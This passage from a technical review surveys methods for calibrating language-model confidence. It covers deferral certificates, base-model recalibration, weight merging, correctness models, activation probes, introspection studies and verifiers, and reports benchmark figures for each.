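This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With $\delta$ at 5%, a true error rate above $U$ would produce $k$ or fewer mistakes less than 5% of the time. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance, so Shen divides the 5% equally among them. The system then uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the error budget. If no threshold qualifies, it passes every question to a person.

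These requirements are strict. The models used about 20 different confidence values on average, which leaves 0.25% for each threshold. A model that answers all 200 questions qualifies for a 20% budget only if it makes at most 24 mistakes (12%), and for a 10% budget only if it makes at most eight (4%). As noted in the size comparison, only three of the 22 combinations qualified for any autonomy at 20%, and none did at 10%.

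The small sample partly explains that refusal. Qwen2.5 14B got about 8% of all the ARC questions wrong, which is within a 10% error budget, but proving this to the required standard would take roughly 2,000 graded questions. Gemma-3 12B got only 10.8% wrong and still failed to qualify with a 20% budget, whereas the slightly less accurate Qwen2.5 7B qualified while answering 93.3% of the questions. Qwen's confidence scores were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the particular 200 questions drawn may also have helped it.

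The certificate holds only if later questions come from the same source as the graded ones. Shen applied thresholds that met the 20% budget on ARC to TruthfulQA, and all five models tested exceeded the budget, by between 1.3 and 30.6 points. The rescaling formulas also depended on the test. The best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 cases that temperature scaling could handle, using a single temperature for all models and tests gave an average ECE of 0.157, compared with 0.072 when each model had its own temperature for each test.

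### Choosing a temperature without graded answers

Grading a new sample of answers for every model and task is expensive, especially in subjects such as medicine that require experts. The base model is usually well calibrated on short answers, so the developer can use its confidence as the target instead. This requires a set of questions but no graded answers.

The obvious method is to choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that this makes the tuned model underconfident. The base model's confidence estimates the accuracy of its own answers, not the tuned model's. If the base model is right 50% of the time and the tuned model 56%, a tuned model that matches the base model's confidence perfectly is six points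 underconfident.

Questions on which the two models choose different answers distort the fit. With two options, if the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than 50%, the closest match is an infinite temperature, which splits the probability evenly. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature far too high. Luo and colleagues therefore fit only on questions where the models agree, a method they call disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA). On MMLU, it cut the ECE of Gemma-3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086, compared with 0.098 for temperature scaling with graded answers.

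DACA discards every question on which the two models disagree, although tuning may have changed the model most on those questions. In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two models' intermediate layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and applying its output layer to an intermediate state gives a rough prediction of its final answer. When the two models agree, these predictions stay similar and tuning mainly raises the final confidence. When they disagree, the predictions diverge sharply at some intermediate layer.

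Their method, Dual-Align, finds the layer with the largest split for each question. It then measures how evenly support for the chosen option is spread over the layers from that point on, using an entropy that tends to be abnormally low in overconfident models. Finally, it searches for the single temperature that brings both this entropy and the final probabilities closest to the base model's, giving more weight to the entropy and less to the final probabilities when the split is sharper. The table gives ECE on MMLU.

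| Model | Untreated | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align comes close to temperature scaling with graded answers in all three models. The gains were less impressive at other sizes of Qwen2.5. ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.094 at 7 billion parameters, but only from 0.113 to 0.092 at 32 billion. Both results were one or two points better than DACA's. It is also unclear why matching an entropy across layers should indicate how often an answer is right. Luo and colleagues prove that a bound on the calibration error shrinks as the entropies get closer, but the bound includes a constant of unknown size.

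Both methods produce a single temperature, and the base model is used only to help choose it. They can come close to the result of choosing the temperature with graded answers, but they barely change the ranking of answers.

### Having the base model re-score the answer

The base model can instead supply a separate confidence for every answer. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, do this in two ways. In the direct version, ReEval, the tuned model answers the question, the base model reads the question and the answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's $L$ tokens:

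$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \text{ given } x \text{ and the earlier tokens}).$$

This requires a pass through a second model for every answer. A version called Proj avoids most of that computation. In each model, the last layer produces a vector for every token, and an output layer turns the vector into probabilities. Proj learns a linear map from the tuned model's vector to the base model's vector for the same text, then applies the base model's output layer to the result. Learning the map requires questions but no graded answers, and the tuned model still uses its own vectors to generate answers.

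Tan and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2 7B. The table shows their ECE figures averaged over the three models. All the datasets except MMLU require free-form answers.

| Dataset | Untreated | ReEval | Proj | Temperature from graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
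| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Averaged over all results, ReEval's ECE was 43% lower than that of asking the model for its confidence, the best rival method that needs no graded answers. But on three of the five datasets much of the error remained, and a temperature fitted to graded answers did far better. The exception was MMLU, where the result probably reflects how the researchers fitted the temperature more than the limits of the technique, since the same technique reached an ECE of 0.023 on MMLU in the Dual-Align study.

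Averaging the token probabilities may explain some of the remaining overconfidence. If the base model gives 30% to the first token of a name and 98% to each of the two tokens that complete it, the average is 75%, but the model would produce that name only about 29% of the time. The theory of base-model calibration is about the total probability of all answers with the same meaning, which can be far from this average.

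In the same experiments, re-scoring reduced calibration error more than scale alone did. On TriviaQA, the uncorrected ECE of tuned Qwen2.5 fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion. With ReEval, ECE was 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.044 for the largest. Correction also helped after every stage of OLMo-2's tuning. ECE with Proj stayed between 0.027 and 0.058, while uncorrected ECE rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR.

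Proj is trained without labels for which answers are right, so it does not adapt to the accuracy on one set of questions. When Tan and colleagues trained it for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset and tested it on another, its ECE was on average the same as when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. The ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089 in the same test. They conclude that tuning does not destroy the base model's calibration information, since a linear map can recover much of it from the tuned model's last layer. Replacing the linear map with a three-layer network lowered ECE only from 0.138 to 0.123, which supports this conclusion.

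It is less certain whether BaseCal ranks answers better, because the study doesn't report AUROC. At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers that Proj keeps are more accurate than those the untreated model keeps, but lowering every confidence would have the same effect by keeping fewer answers. A fair comparison would fix the share of questions answered. The Brier scores are more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, ReEval and temperature scaling had similar ECE (0.038 and 0.031), but ReEval's Brier score was much lower (0.147 compared with 0.202), which suggests better discrimination. On TriviaQA, the two Brier scores were almost equal, at about 0.17.

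### When the model reasons first

Tan and colleagues did not test complex reasoning, where the theory gives little reason to expect the base model to be calibrated. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) report in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that confidence taken from the base model was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they studied.

Their alternative measures how often the tuned model agrees with itself. For each ungraded question, they sample two responses and record only whether the final answers match. A single match is weak evidence, but the match rate over many questions is informative. If the second answer matches the first in 70 of 100 cases where the first had a token confidence near 95%, the method maps 95% to about 70%. It fits this mapping with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never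 decreases. Once the mapping is fitted, each new question needs only one response.

Zollo and colleagues tested the method on nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that it substantially improved calibration. They also proved that, with enough questions, the mapped confidence will match how often the model repeats its answer. It will therefore match accuracy only as closely as that repetition rate does.

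### Blending the two sets of weights

The base model can also lend its weights. Hu and colleagues average each weight of the base model with the corresponding weight of the tuned one:

$$w = (1-\lambda)\,w_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,w_{\text{tuned}}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the tuned one. Their main results come from models on an arc between the two rather than a straight line, but the choice made almost no difference. The result is a new model rather than an add-on, though making it requires neither training nor a graphics processor.

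The table includes IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format, length and content.

| Model | λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20% |
| | 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.22 | 52% |
| | 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.34 | 78% |
| | 1 (tuned) | 47.8% | 0.48 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 (base) | 43.6% | 0.06 | 29% |
| | 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.15 | 51% |
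| | 0.9 | 45.0% | 0.28 | 57% |
| | 1 (tuned) | 43.1% | 0.45 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (base) | 32.7% | 0.06 | 8% |
| | 0.5 | 36.5% | 0.05 | 24% |
| | 0.9 | 37.7% | 0.06 | 39% |
| | 1 (tuned) | 37.7% | 0.19 | 73% |

For both Gemma-3 27B and Qwen2.5 7B, averaging the base and tuned weights equally produces a model that is more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either the base or the tuned version and has less than half the tuned version's ECE. The small rise in accuracy does not explain the lower ECE. By the rough calculation used for the size comparison, tuned Gemma-3 27B overstates its odds of being right by a factor of about 24, and the averaged model by a factor of about 2.6.

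Llama-3.1-8B gave the best single result. On GPQA, the blend at $\lambda = 0.7$ had 33.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the tuned model. But the same blend lowered the IFEval score from 73% to 29%, so the model lost much of the instruction-following ability that tuning was meant to provide. An even blend also lowered the tuned model's accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, from 63% to 53% in Gemma-3 27B and from 49% to 29% in Qwen2.5 7B.

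Hu and colleagues conclude that merging becomes more effective in larger models. In Gemma-3, the best blend beat the tuned model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by less than one point at 4 billion parameters and by more than four at 12 and 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, however, the accuracy gain was about five points at 3 billion parameters and under three at 7 billion. The even blend removed between 50% and 58% of the tuned model's ECE in all three Gemma-3 models, and this share did not increase with model size.

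Safety declined quickly as the share of base weights grew. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3 12B scored 43.2 before tuning and 86.4 after. Replacing only a tenth of the tuned weights, at $\lambda = 0.9$, lowered the score to 58.2. At the same $\lambda$, Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's score. Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, rose by a few points at most.

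The paper argues that merging adds no new danger, because anyone can already download the base model. This addresses deliberate misuse, but if a company served a merged model to the public, its users would still see more toxic output than they would from the tuned model.

### A direct test of training against rescaling

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved the correction into training in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* because temperatures transfer poorly. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own scaling factor and offset. An inner optimization tunes the model on example answers under these adjustments, while an outer one chooses the adjustments that make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. This counteracts overconfidence without using the correct answers to those questions.

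They compared CALM with temperature scaling on four preference-tuned models. The matched setting used multiple-choice questions for both fitting and testing. The shifted setting used Alpaca's general instructions for fitting and multiple-choice questions for testing. All figures except those in the last column are ECE.

| Model | Untreated | Temperature, matched | CALM, matched | Temperature, shifted | CALM, shifted | Accuracy, untreated → CALM shifted |
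|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, beat CALM on all four models when the fitting and test questions matched. When they differed, CALM had the lower ECE on three models, and temperature scaling left two models worse than no correction. This second test is hard on temperature scaling because it changes the format as well as the subject, and few developers would fit a temperature on general instructions and then use it on lettered options. CALM's best improvement, on Mistral, came with a loss of eight points of accuracy, and results for Mistral and Llama varied considerably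 between repeat runs.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning reduced ECE on these four models to between 0.02 and 0.07 in its original trial, but when Jin and colleagues ran it on matched questions, ECE ended near 0.24 on all four. The method may therefore depend heavily on its settings, which a developer would have to tune with graded answers.

### What access each correction needs

The methods differ most in what they require. "Fitting" in the table means the one-time work before the system goes into use.

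| Method | From the tuned model | From the base model | Graded answers | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | A confidence for each answer | Nothing | For each task | Almost none |
| DACA | Option probabilities | Option probabilities, for fitting | None | Almost none |
| Dual-Align | Internal layers, for fitting | Internal layers, for fitting | None | Almost none |
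| ReEval | The text of the answer | Token probabilities | None | One pass through the base model |
| Proj | Last-layer vectors | The whole model for fitting, then its output layer | None | Very little |
| Two-response agreement | Two responses per question for fitting, and a raw confidence | Nothing | None | Almost none |
| Weight merging | All weights | All weights | Only to choose λ | None |
| CALM | All weights, and a training run | Nothing | For training | None |

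Users of commercial assistants cannot apply most of these corrections, because developers rarely release the weights or the base version. They can still use temperature and Platt scaling, which need only a stated confidence. They can also use DACA if the service returns option probabilities, because the base model does not have to be related to the tuned one. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3 12B to choose a temperature for GPT-4o, and ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

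ReEval needs even less from the assistant, because any open base model could score the text of its answers. However, Tan and colleagues tested it only on matching pairs of models. A smaller, unrelated base model would probably give low probabilities to correct answers it had never learned, and the system would then withhold some of the assistant's best answers.

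## Correctness models and internal probes: can something else judge the answer better?

BaseCal uses a base model to re-score an assistant's answers without using information about which answers were right. A monitor can instead be trained on questions and the assistant's answers, with each answer marked right or wrong. It learns to estimate the probability that a new answer is right, while the assistant's weights stay fixed.

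One kind of monitor is a correctness model, a second language model that reads the question and the answer. Developers add a prompt such as "Is this response correct?" and train the model with cross-entropy loss to predict "yes" for right answers and "no" for wrong ones. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is the confidence, as in P(True). A correctness model needs only text, so it can judge a commercial assistant whose weights and token probabilities are secret.

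The other kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's activations. A simple probe takes the vector $h$ from one layer, for example at the last token of the answer, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Developers fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to graded answers. The probe adds almost no computation because the assistant has already produced $h$, but it requires access to the assistant's internals.

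### Prompting, probing and fine-tuning compared

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compared these options on the same Llama 2 and Mistral models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The probe was a small neural network that read the last layer. The fine-tuned versions used low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that also let the model's internal features change. The training data was about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets.

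On multiple-choice MMLU questions, the probe was enough to beat methods that used no graded answers. When the researchers asked for free-form answers instead, good results required fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the methods that used none. The best prompted model was far worse than the weakest fine-tuned one at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Training a monitor can also make it overconfident. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, the fine-tuned models had an average ECE of 0.299. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.108, while AUROC hardly changed (0.702 and 0.716).

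Kapoor and colleagues also found that capable models could learn to judge other models' answers without access to their internals. This suggested that a monitor did not have to be a version of the assistant it judged.

### One monitor trained on eight models' records

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) built on this idea. Eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters wrote free-form answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model with the answer key graded them. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 answers from a single model to make a specific correctness model. To make the generalized correctness model, they fine-tuned it on the answers from all eight, with the answering model's name in the prompt.

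The table compares both with the assistant's own P(True). The generalized model's training data included Llama3-70B but not the other two assistants.

| Assistant judged | ECE: own P(True) | Specific | Generalized | AUROC: own P(True) | Specific | Generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.584 | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
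| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The generalized 8-billion-parameter monitor was far better than Llama3-70B at identifying Llama's mistakes. When at most 5% of the answers given could be wrong, the monitor allowed the system to answer 30.0 percentage points more of the questions than Llama's own logits did, and 10.8 points more than a specific correctness model did.

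The comparison with P(True) is uneven because Llama had not been trained on graded answers. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B on its own record of graded answers, its ECE fell to 0.029, about the same as the monitors', and its AUROC rose to 0.788. Training on graded answers therefore explains the monitors' better calibration and most of their better ranking. The rest of the ranking gain probably comes from the other assistants' records, since the specific Qwen3-8B monitor did only slightly better than the trained Llama.

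The monitor added little for Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model. The model's own P(True) ranked answers almost as well as the monitor did, and simple rescaling might have fixed most of its calibration error.

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out what the monitor relied on. Giving the generalized model the assistant's chosen letter as well as the question raised its accuracy at predicting correctness by seven points, compared with four for the specific model. The wording of the full response helped further. Removing the assistant's name from the version given only the letter lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

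Much of the monitor's performance therefore seems to come from checking the answer against what it has learned about the subject. When a question is too hard for the monitor, it has to rely on the wording of the response and on which kinds of question models usually get wrong.

### Judging assistants that reveal only text

Strong assistants now make few mistakes on MMLU, so a monitor for them has to learn from harder questions. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) chose 20 benchmarks, 11 of them with images, aiming for ones where strong models get 20% to 80% of questions right. They collected 32,419 graded answers from seven assistants, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads text and images.

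The table gives results for 1,953 answers to new questions. Platt scaling is the two-parameter rescaling of the odds described earlier.

| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.232 | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence combined with response length | 0.021 | 0.229 | 0.649 |
| Pinocchio | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.863 |

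A summary box in the paper compares AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.65, but the results table lists 0.863 for Pinocchio. The 0.65 is for stated confidence combined with response length. Stated confidence alone reached 0.610.

Rescaled stated confidence has a lower ECE than Pinocchio, but its Brier score of 0.232 is barely better than the 0.25 from always predicting the average accuracy of about 52%. Pinocchio's advantage comes almost entirely from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

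This comparison covers answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, the weaker assistants in the training data. Pinocchio did about as well on answers from the four stronger ones, with AUROCs from 0.852 to 0.862, but the only published baseline for those is response length, which reached about 0.6.

Pinocchio's performance comes partly from identifying which benchmark a question belongs to. Accuracy ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another, so a monitor can get a good AUROC partly by giving low scores to everything from a hard benchmark. When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of the benchmark and the assistant from the prompt, AUROC fell to 0.813. Within a single benchmark it averaged 0.793, with 0.958 on LiveBench but only 0.653 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

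They also tested Pinocchio on 397 questions that some assistants answered correctly and others did not. Answers to the same question share its difficulty, so a monitor can rank them only by their content. Pinocchio ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72.6% of the time, which is well above chance. This is a more realistic estimate than 0.863 of how well it can judge competing answers to one question. Adding or removing hedges such as "maybe" changed the overall AUROC by less than 0.02, so the monitor was not relying only on cautious wording.

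A separate test compared three ways of reading confidence from the monitor. Its trained output had an AUROC of 0.859, a probe of its activations had 0.878, and the probability it stated in text had 0.749. Even though the monitor was trained to judge correctness, the probability it stated left out much of the available information.

### Do models have private knowledge of their own mistakes?

If an external monitor can judge an assistant's answers better than the assistant can, the assistant may have no special knowledge of its own correctness. Philosophers call such knowledge privileged access. For example, people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to infer it. A language model with privileged access would have information about its correctness that a monitor could not get from the question and the answer. Developers would then have a reason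 to read each assistant's activations, whereas without privileged access, one external monitor could serve many assistants.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, but always predicting success would have been right 78.3% of the time, because Llama answers that share of the questions correctly. The AUROCs are more informative and were also almost equal, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen.

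When the two models could also see Llama's answer, Qwen was much better than Llama at judging whether it was correct, with an AUROC of 0.875 compared with 0.788. Qwen is the more accurate model on MMLU, so it can probably recognize more of Llama's mistakes. In another test, five smaller models judged each other's answers without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, and it judged its own answers least well.

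#### Confidence that models share

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence describes that model in particular. They asked 20 models to say, yes or no, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks.

Two models can disagree often and still rank questions by difficulty in the same order. Suppose one answers yes to the 80 easiest of 100 questions and the other to the 50 easiest. They differ only in how easy a question must be to get a yes, but they disagree on 30 questions and the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.5. Moran and Whiting used tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the agreement between the underlying rankings. On tests of factual knowledge, a single shared scale of difficulty explained most of the variation.

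They then looked at questions where one model said yes and another said no. If confidence reflected individual ability, the model that said yes should have been right more often. This difference was tiny, and it disappeared after they accounted for differences in overall accuracy. Maths seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models tried to solve the problems before replying, so their confidence came from an attempt and not from prior self-knowledge.

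This is good evidence against relying on a model's yes-or-no verdict, but it does not rule out useful information elsewhere. On half the benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of the reasoning before the verdict predicted success better than the typical model's verdict did.

Models also tend to be more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own, a bias that an outside judge avoids. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six open models by presenting every option of an MMLU question in turn, either as the model's own reply or as the user's suggestion. Presenting an option as the model's own reply raised average confidence by 16 points when measured by P(True), 18 points by stated percentages and 27 points by verbal ratings such as "high". Three of the four options are wrong, so most of this extra confidence went to wrong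 answers.

Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. But the experiment does not test privileged access, because the researchers planted the "own" replies. The model had not produced most of them, so it could have no internal record of producing them.

#### Evidence for self-knowledge

Experiments on behaviour have been more favourable to self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models fine-tuned to predict it. Song and colleagues replied that models generally predict similar models well, and that a model is most similar to itself. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model could also succeed by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and reporting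 that.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of predictions. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of their errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%.

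Explanations by the model that made the decision scored between 30% and 36%, depending on the model family. Explanations of the same decisions by models from other families scored 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. This small advantage appeared in all five families, including Gemma 3, whose models wrote no separate reasoning that could have given them extra information.

This is evidence that a model has some privileged access to how it makes decisions, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether its answers are correct. For example, a model can accurately explain that it relies on a patient's age and still be wrong about the patient.

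#### What activations add to output probabilities

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and then let it try again. They applied a probe to the activations at the line break directly after the answer, before the model had processed the request to check it.

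The probe predicted the later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness. The gap was wider among wrong answers, at 0.958 against 0.715. The activations therefore contained an evaluation of the answer that the model's outputs only partly revealed.

However, a probe that predicts Gemma's verdict doesn't necessarily predict whether the answer is right, since Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The results for wrong answers that Gemma changed are more relevant. The probe predicted which of the new answers would be right, though only weakly (AUROC 0.614), while the output signals did no better than chance (0.475). The probe was compared only with Gemma's own outputs, so another model might have supplied the same information.

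#### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared a probe that read the model's own activations with probes that read other models' activations on the same question.

On the full tests, the model's own activations usually offered no advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that has learned when Gemma succeeds will therefore usually predict when Llama succeeds, which could hide any private information in Llama's own activations.

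The researchers then evaluated the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes of the model's own activations were now consistently better on factual questions, but still had no advantage on maths problems. A plausible explanation is that whether a model can recall a fact depends on what that model has learned, while any capable reader can see how hard a maths problem is.

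This reconciles much of the earlier evidence, but the private signal has little practical use. In a version that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the three smaller models' advantage on factual questions was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The larger model had a similar advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third. The published gaps imply that the smaller models' own probes had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. A monitor that reads the finished answer and knows the subject has far more information for judging whether the answer is correct.

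### When the topic changes

A probe may also learn the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so activations linked to its judgement will predict correctness in the training data. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated judgement from correctness by collecting right answers that a model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

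Lu trained simple probes on maths problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse, in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Although the training labels recorded only whether each answer was right, the probes learned to detect the model's endorsement more than correctness. In all eight tests, they ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected more often than not, at rates from 57% to 87%.

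Lu selected these cases because judgement and truth conflict in them, so the results do not show how often a probe fails in normal use. The two agree on most answers, so a probe of this kind can still have a good average AUROC. But it is likely to miss wrong answers that the model itself judges correct, which is where a separate monitor would be most valuable.

Correctness models have done better on new topics, at least at ranking answers. Xiao and colleagues tested the generalized model, trained on MMLU, against a monitor trained on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the two had almost the same AUROC (0.896 and 0.895), but the generalized model's ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the monitor. Recalibrating the generalized model on 5% of TriviaQA, about 700 graded answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes and colleagues left five benchmarks at a time out of the training data, and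 AUROC averaged 0.875 on the held-out benchmarks and 0.877 on the rest.

A developer who moves a correctness model to a new subject can therefore often still use its ranking of answers, but should not trust its probabilities without a new sample of graded answers.

### When the assistant changes

Pinocchio also transferred to 13 assistants that were not in its training data, with an average AUROC of 0.814. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Hayes and colleagues trained the monitor, the AUROC was 0.804. Its probabilities transferred less well. On four open models, the pooled ECE was 0.259, and recalibration with 100 graded answers lowered it to between 0.058 and 0.076, depending on the method.

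The mix of assistants in the training data made a large difference. A version trained only on answers from the four strongest had an average AUROC of 0.649 on 11 unseen assistants. Adding answers from three weaker assistants raised this to 0.814. Weaker assistants supply kinds of mistakes that stronger ones rarely make, but the extra answers also made the training set larger, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

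Probes are harder to transfer between models because their weights refer to particular positions in one model's activation vectors, and those positions mean something different in another model. Further tuning can also shift a model's activations, so a developer would have to retest the probe after every update and perhaps retrain it.

### Graded answers and cost

Grading answers is usually the main expense. Hayes and colleagues found that 5,000 graded answers gave 96% of the AUROC from the full training set, and 2,000 gave 91%. Making the monitor larger helped much less, since a version with 0.8 billion parameters reached 99% of the largest one's AUROC. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs.

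Once trained, a correctness model needs only a single pass over the question and answer, which took the generalized model about 0.125 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that requires no training, giving Qwen3-32B the five most similar graded examples before it judged each answer. This took about 2.6 seconds per answer and was less accurate. For Gemma3-27B's answers, its AUROC was 0.796 and its ECE 0.119, compared with 0.865 and 0.029 for the trained monitor.

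Grading also determines what a monitor treats as a mistake. Hayes and colleagues marked refusals as incorrect, so their monitor learns to give them low scores, even when refusing was the right response. The grades apply to whole answers, so the scores do too. When the researchers used Pinocchio to judge individual steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53. A controller could use such a score to hold back a doubtful answer, but not to find the step that went wrong.

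## Verifiers and meta-controllers: acting on doubt

A confidence estimate affects the user only when part of the system acts on it. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, as in Shen's deferral certificate. More elaborate designs use a verifier, which accepts or rejects a finished answer, or a meta-controller, which chooses whether to return the answer, try again, pass the question to a stronger model or decline.

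### A verifier's effect on coverage and accuracy

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The system therefore gives 62 answers, about 87% of which are right, but withholds six right ones.

Right answers are 4.5 times as likely as wrong ones to pass this verifier, so passing raises the odds that an answer is right from 1.5 to 6.75, which is 87% accuracy. A stricter verifier that accepts 45% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same ratio, so it gives the same accuracy, but the system then answers only 31% of the questions.

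A learned verifier may be a correctness model with a threshold, a reward model, or a language model prompted to judge answers. It has usually learned from much the same text as the generator, so it may accept the same misconceptions. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, coverage rises to 82% and accuracy falls to 66%. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B confirmed about 70% of its own wrong answers.

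Adding a second verifier and requiring both to accept helps only if the two make different mistakes. In the table's hypothetical case of partly shared errors, a quarter of the wrong answers are common misconceptions. Each verifier accepts 65% of these and 5% of the other wrong answers, so it still accepts 20% of all wrong answers.

| Set-up | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
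| No verifier | 100% | 60% |
| One verifier | 62% | 87% |
| Two verifiers, independent errors | 50% | 97% |
| Two verifiers, partly shared errors | 53% | 92% |
| Two verifiers, identical errors | 62% | 87% |

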